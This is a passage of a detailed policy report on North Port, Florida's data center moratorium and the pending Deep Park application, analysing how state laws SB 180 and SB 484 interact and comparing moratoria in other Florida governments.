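A utility's rates must "reasonably ensure" that each large load customer pays the full cost of serving it. That cost includes the connection, maintenance, and any new power plants and transmission lines. Other customers may not bear the risk that a large one fails to pay. Utilities had until October 1, 2026, to file compliant rates with the Florida Public Service Commission, which regulates them. Florida Power & Light's July terms include minimum bills and collateral, two of the tools the law lists, but the commission still had to decide whether the filed rates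 complied.

SB 484 also has stricter rules on water permits. A large data center that requests a permit for at least 100,000 gallons a day must report how much water it will use for cooling. These rules may not apply to Deep Park, because it would buy its water from the public supply and might not need its own permit. In that case, North Port would have to get the cooling figure through its own review.

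Under the provision most important to the moratorium, local governments "maintain" their authority over planning and land development regulation "granted by law with respect to large load customers." The provision took effect as soon as DeSantis signed the law.

### Whether SB 484 overrides SB 180

Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026) concludes that state law allows a moratorium, at least for data centers of 50 MW or more. According to the report, SB 484 came after SB 180 and put no limits on the county's authority over large load customers, so neither a moratorium nor later rules for these data centers would conflict with SB 180.

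Other parts of SB 484 support them. The Legislature said it intended local plans and regulations to address the effects of large data centers, which is hard to do without making some rules stricter. The law also forbids water permits for large data centers that local zoning prohibits. DeSantis said SB 484 ensured that local governments could "reject data center development in their communities," according to the trade site Baxtel.

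The authority provision is worded more weakly than that. Maintaining a power means keeping it, and in May 2026 cities had only the power that SB 180 had left them. "Granted by law" can easily mean granted by all of Florida's laws, including SB 180. The Legislature could have written that cities may regulate large data centers "notwithstanding" SB 180, which is the usual way to override an earlier law, but SB 484 does not mention SB 180.

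FSU College of Law's *Local Governments Still Matter* describes local authority under SB 484 as "subject to state and local law." It explains that the new statewide utility rules do not replace local land use decisions. The provision on local authority therefore has a purpose even if it does not override SB 180. A judge could also reconcile the two laws by concluding that cities may write stricter data center rules once SB 180's restrictions end.

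Brevard County's experience shows the risk of relying on the Legislature's general intentions. Because of SB 180, the county lost plan amendments protecting the Indian River Lagoon, even though the Legislature had required those protections, according to 1000 Friends of Florida. Palm Beach County's argument is somewhat stronger because SB 484 came after SB 180, but its staff were more certain than the text justifies. They also exempted hurricane-damaged property from the moratorium, so the county depended less on that argument. Pinellas County officials were waiting for legal opinions on the same question, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers*.

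SB 484's authority provision does not apply to data centers below 50 MW, so a city that pauses them has only its arguments about SB 180. A city may therefore have a better legal basis for pausing a very large data center than a small one. Lakeland and Palm Beach set their thresholds at 50 MW, which let them invoke SB 484 for every project they paused. Pasco County and Bay County set lower thresholds, at 2.5 MW and 5 MW respectively. North Port's moratorium covers new data center applications of any size, so the city would have to defend the pause on projects below 50 MW without SB 484.

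### Applying the laws to Deep Park

Published descriptions of the Deep Park site mention wetlands, ditches and invasive plants, but no buildings. The city's page on the application doesn't mention storm damage there. But Hurricane Milton came ashore at Siesta Key, about 30 miles away, with sustained winds of 120 mph, so the site probably had some wind and flooding.

Section 28 does not define "damaged." It covers new construction as well as rebuilding, so undeveloped land can qualify in principle. A judge might count fallen trees or a collapsed ditch, but that interpretation would exempt much of Sarasota County and leave the moratorium with little to cover. The company has owned its land since November 2022, before all three hurricanes, and should have any photographs, repair bills or insurance claims that exist. Damage to one of the site's three parcels might exempt only that parcel.

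The city's wording could make the exemption broader than necessary. Suncoast Searchlight described the clause as covering property "impacted" by the hurricanes, while SB 180 refers to property "damaged" by them. Milton had some impact on almost all land in the county. If the ordinance does use "impacted," the company could claim the exemption without proving damage. The commissioners could have prevented this by changing the word to "damaged" before the second reading.

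The result for Deep Park depends on the damage and the load together:

| Storm damage | Expected peak load | Effect on the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| No | 50 MW or more | The moratorium covers Deep Park. The city can defend it under its reading of SB 180 and can also invoke SB 484. |
| No | Below 50 MW | The moratorium covers Deep Park, but the city has to defend it under SB 180 alone. |
| Yes | 50 MW or more | The ordinance exempts Deep Park. The city could remove the exemption only if SB 484 overrides SB 180. |
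| Yes | Below 50 MW | The ordinance exempts Deep Park, and SB 180 forbids the city to remove the exemption. |

The first row seems most likely, because the site was apparently open land and the buildings are large enough for more than 50 MW. But the company had not committed to a load, and it has reasons to forecast one just under the threshold: a lower forecast would weaken the city's case and might avoid the utility's special rates. The city could respond by making the forecast load a limit in any approval.

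### What happens when SB 180's restrictions end

An 18-month pause starting at the scheduled second reading on September 22, 2026, would end on March 22, 2028. Section 28's restrictions on new rules end on October 1, 2027, so North Port would have almost six months before the pause ended to adopt stricter rules for data centers of any size.

A one-year moratorium starting the same day would have expired nine days before SB 180's restrictions did. Under Vice Mayor Barbara Langdon's six-month alternative, with code changes in place around January 2027, the city would have had to adopt its new rules while SB 180 still restricted them.

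Rules that North Port adopted before October 2027 could be void if they were more burdensome than the existing code. For data centers of at least 50 MW, the city could cite SB 484 to defend such rules. For smaller data centers, waiting until October 2027 would be safer. A state study of large data centers, due July 1, 2027, would give staff more evidence in the meantime.

The commissioners could not safely hold a first reading in September and the final vote in October, because SB 180 forbids proposing burdensome rules as well as adopting them. If they waited until October 1 to introduce the rules, they would have 173 days before the pause ended, which is enough for two readings of a code change. A change to the comprehensive plan would leave less time to spare, since it also needs a hearing before the local planning board and review by state agencies.

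If the moratorium violated SB 180, it would be void from the start and would not become valid when the restrictions end, so the commissioners would have to adopt a new one. Section 28, including the right to sue, remains law until June 30, 2028, about three months after the moratorium would end.

Another hurricane could disrupt this schedule. Section 18 of SB 180 is permanent and applies to counties that are in a federal disaster declaration and within 100 miles of a hurricane's track, along with their cities. For one year after the hurricane makes landfall, they may not propose or adopt burdensome development rules or a moratorium on any property, damaged or not, and anyone may sue to enforce the ban. If a hurricane struck near North Port in September 2027, the city could not extend its pause or adopt stricter rules until September 2028, unless a court decided that SB 484 allowed it to for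 the largest data centers.

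## The final vote and the rules to be written during the pause

The commissioners took up the moratorium again on Tuesday, September 22, and adopted it, Sarasota Magazine reported the next day. The City of North Port's data center page lists a discussion at that meeting, starting just under three hours into the recording, but does not give the vote count or mention any change to the text.

A change to the hurricane exemption or to the treatment of pending applications could have greatly affected Deep Park. If the commissioners changed nothing, the August 31 terms stand, and staff can review the project but the city cannot approve it until March 22, 2028.

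### The application in the fall

Doleatto reported that, as of September 10, the city had not announced whether the revised plans were complete enough for full technical review. According to the city's page in mid-November, the application was still pending, and staff had finished a sufficiency review and were waiting for the company to fix the problems they found.

That description could be out of date. Someone updated the page after September 22 to add that night's meeting, but the paragraph with the description may date from before the company resubmitted its plans on August 31. If the paragraph was current, staff had found the revised plans insufficient too, and the state's time limit for a decision had not started to run.

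The dates don't quite fit the second explanation. The city's 2024 draft procedures set 30-day periods, so staff would have finished checking the revised plans by September 30, and the company would have had until about October 30 to respond. By mid-November, staff should have either received a response or denied the application, unless the final code allows more time or the city granted an extension.

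Staff may also have had trouble getting the most useful information. They could ask for the electrical load and the cooling design, but because the code had no data center standards, the company could reply that no rule required it to provide either.

The company could use the pause to have Florida Power & Light study the grid and to look for a tenant. If it had started the grid study right after the September workshop, it would have had the results between March and June 2027, at least nine months before the moratorium was due to end.

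The city manager's resignation and the commission election are both in November, so the people who write and adopt the new rules may not be the ones who asked for them.

### The three items postponed to September 8

The commissioners were due to return on September 8 to the three items they had put off on the night of the hearing, but the city's list of past meetings on data centers has no entry for that date. They may have postponed the items again, or the city may have left a short discussion off the list.

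The city was considering land-use rules on water, electricity, noise, emergency services, environmental protection and infrastructure, according to Doleatto. For any of these to work, the city code must first define a data center. Warehouses are already allowed on the Deep Park land, and a large warehouse looks much like a data center from the outside. Without a definition, an owner could build a warehouse during the pause, fill it with servers later and argue that its use had not changed. The substation needed to power the servers would reveal the plan, but the city would still need a rule to enforce.

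Electrical load is an unreliable basis for defining a data center because it depends on equipment that a tenant may not have chosen yet and will replace every few years. Floor area appears on the plans and is harder to change, but a definition based on it alone could cover a hospital's or a bank's computer rooms. Vice Mayor Barbara Langdon worried about that kind of overreach in July. The city could avoid both problems by covering buildings used mainly to house computers for other people, whatever their load, and setting stricter conditions for larger buildings.

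Some ordinary-looking rules could decide whether Deep Park fits on its site at all. Residents asked for large setbacks from homes. If the 112-acre site were a square about 2,200 feet on a side, a 500-foot setback from every edge would leave

(2,200 − 1,000)² = 1.44 million square feet,

or about 33 acres, for buildings and equipment. Seven single-story buildings would cover about 21 acres, so they would fit, with the stormwater ponds in the setback. A 750-foot setback would leave

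(2,200 − 1,500)² = 490,000 square feet,

or about 11 acres. The company would then have to build at least two stories and would have almost no room left for generators, chillers and roads. The real site is not a square, and the city might measure setbacks from homes instead of property lines. Still, a few hundred feet could make the difference between regulating this project and preventing it.

In July, city staff had the Deep Park application while commissioners were asking in public what the developer wanted to build. Under a notice rule, commissioners would at least learn when a nondisclosure agreement prevented staff from discussing a project. But a company can request confidentiality under state law without such an agreement, so the rule might do less than commissioners hoped unless it also required notice of those requests.

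Most of the application is now public, but a notice rule could still matter for Deep Park. A prospective tenant may ask the city to sign an agreement before the tenant shares its cooling design or power needs, which the revised plans left out. Notice would not make these details public, but commissioners would know that staff had information they could ask about.

Approval by staff could affect the project more than either of the other items. If the code lets staff approve Deep Park's site and development plan, the commissioners might never vote on it, and the hundreds of residents who waited for hours on August 31 would have no hearing to attend.

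Moving the decision to the commission would give commissioners a vote, but they would still have to apply the standards in the code. Their vote would therefore matter much more if the city had written data center standards first.

The change is also legally risky before October 2027, because a new public hearing could easily count as one of the burdensome procedures that SB 180 forbids. The commissioners could adopt a notice rule for nondisclosure agreements at any time. That rule would be much safer, since it would change what staff tell commissioners without changing what landowners must do.

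### How other Florida governments handled a pending project

Three other Florida governments paused data centers while each had a large project under discussion. Lakeland stopped work on its project, but DeSoto and Citrus counties exempted theirs.

| Government | Length | What the pause covers | Pending project | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Port | 18 months | New data centers of any size | Review continues, but no final approval | Application still pending in mid-November |
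| Lakeland | One year | Data centers and other businesses expected to use at least 50 MW | Review stops | Staff began work on permanent rules |
| DeSoto County | One year | Data centers | Rezoning applications exempt | County blocked the proposal again on October 28 |
| Citrus County | One year | Rezonings that could lead to data centers | Earlier rezoning application exempt | Developer withdrew on June 23 |

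All three one-year pauses were due to end before October 1, 2027, when the state's limits on new local rules expire. North Port's is the only pause in the table that lasts beyond that date.

Lakeland's city commissioners passed their moratorium 4-3 on August 3, two weeks later than planned, and it took effect immediately. LkldNow reported that it grew out of opposition to Project Swan, a proposed 600,000-square-foot data center in the west of the city.

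Lakeland could stop its project at less legal risk than North Port. The Lakeland developer had asked only for a conceptual review, in which city departments give early advice on a project's feasibility, according to WUSF's *Hyperscale data center proposed for Lakeland* (2026). Lakeland's code did not list data centers, and a city official said staff could find "no comparable use" in it, which would normally make it hard for a developer to claim a right to build one. North Port's developer, by contrast, had filed a site plan for land where the city already allowed heavy industry.

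Lakeland took its 50 MW threshold from SB 484, Tampa Bay 28 reported, and it is a weak point in the city's approach. The estimate for Deep Park works out to about 56 watts per square foot. At that density, Project Swan would draw

600,000 × 56 watts ≈ 34 MW,

and the moratorium would not cover it. At 100 watts per square foot, about the density of the smaller data center proposed in Pasco County, it would draw 60 MW and the moratorium would apply.

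DeSoto County's commissioners voted 4–0 on July 28 for a one-year moratorium, with the fifth commissioner recusing himself. They exempted the rezoning applications for a data center project of more than 800 acres, which the county had supported and tried to speed up through a special economic program, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026). The project had caused months of public opposition and was the main reason people wanted a pause, so the exemption looked like a victory for the developer.

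Exactly three months later, the county blocked the proposal again, according to WGCU's *DeSoto data center proposal blocked again Wednesday night* (2026). The exemption had entitled the developer to a decision but did not guarantee approval.

Citrus County commissioners unanimously approved a one-year pause on May 26. Commissioner Diana Finegan argued that AI data centers were changing quickly and that the county needed more time to evaluate regulations, according to Floridian Press' *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons*. Commissioner Jeff Kinnard wanted a "good, solid ordinance" to protect residents and the environment before any future project went ahead, Mills reported.

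The pause did not cover an earlier application by the developer Deltona Corporation to rezone land around the Holder Industrial Park. On June 19, the county's planning commission held a nearly nine-hour hearing on the proposal, which would have changed more than 1,300 acres from residential to heavy industrial use. 352today (2026) reported that more than 200 residents attended. Four days later, Deltona withdrew its applications, and the county canceled the hearings scheduled for July 14.

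County commissioners refused Deltona's request to delay the July vote, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Developer withdraws Proposed Data Center Project in Citrus County, Florida*. The company then had to choose between withdrawing and facing a vote it might well lose. North Port Holdings 300 did not ask for a moratorium but will get 18 months before its decision. It could use that time to fix its plans, and some of its opponents may lose interest or move away.

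### Why Deep Park could outlast the pause

Local officials in DeSoto and Citrus did not need a moratorium to stop the projects, because both developers needed a rezoning, and an elected board can usually refuse one without special rules for data centers. Because of the exemptions, those decisions came earlier, when public opposition was strong.

Deep Park probably does not need a rezoning, because the city set the land aside for intensive development in 2002. North Port therefore could not have exempted the project and then voted it down, as DeSoto did. It might have had to approve a plan that met the existing code. That makes the pause more valuable to North Port, but only if the city uses it to change the code.

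If the commissioners adopt nothing by March 2028, the old code will still apply, and the company will have had a year and a half to make its plans comply with it. The old code could also still apply to the project if the commissioners adopt new rules only for later applications, as the city did when it last replaced its development code. A 50 MW threshold could also let the project through, since the company has not committed to a load and could promise to stay at 49 MW.

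The company might also meet the new rules. A closed cooling loop, quieter fans, cleaner generators and a cap on electricity use would add to the cost, but a developer with a wealthy tenant could probably afford them. Many of the August 31 speakers would consider that outcome a failure because they did not want a data center on any terms, but a resident worried mainly about water or noise might be satisfied.

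Ormond Beach, on Florida's Atlantic coast, is using its pause to write a ban. North Port could do the same, which would avoid arguments about noise and water limits. But the ban would have to cover pending applications to stop Deep Park, and it would give the company a larger claim for compensation than an 18-month delay. Strict standards on noise, water and setbacks would be easier to defend if the city could show what each one protected residents from. The city would need to commission the independent noise and water studies that residents requested early enough to use the results before March 2028.
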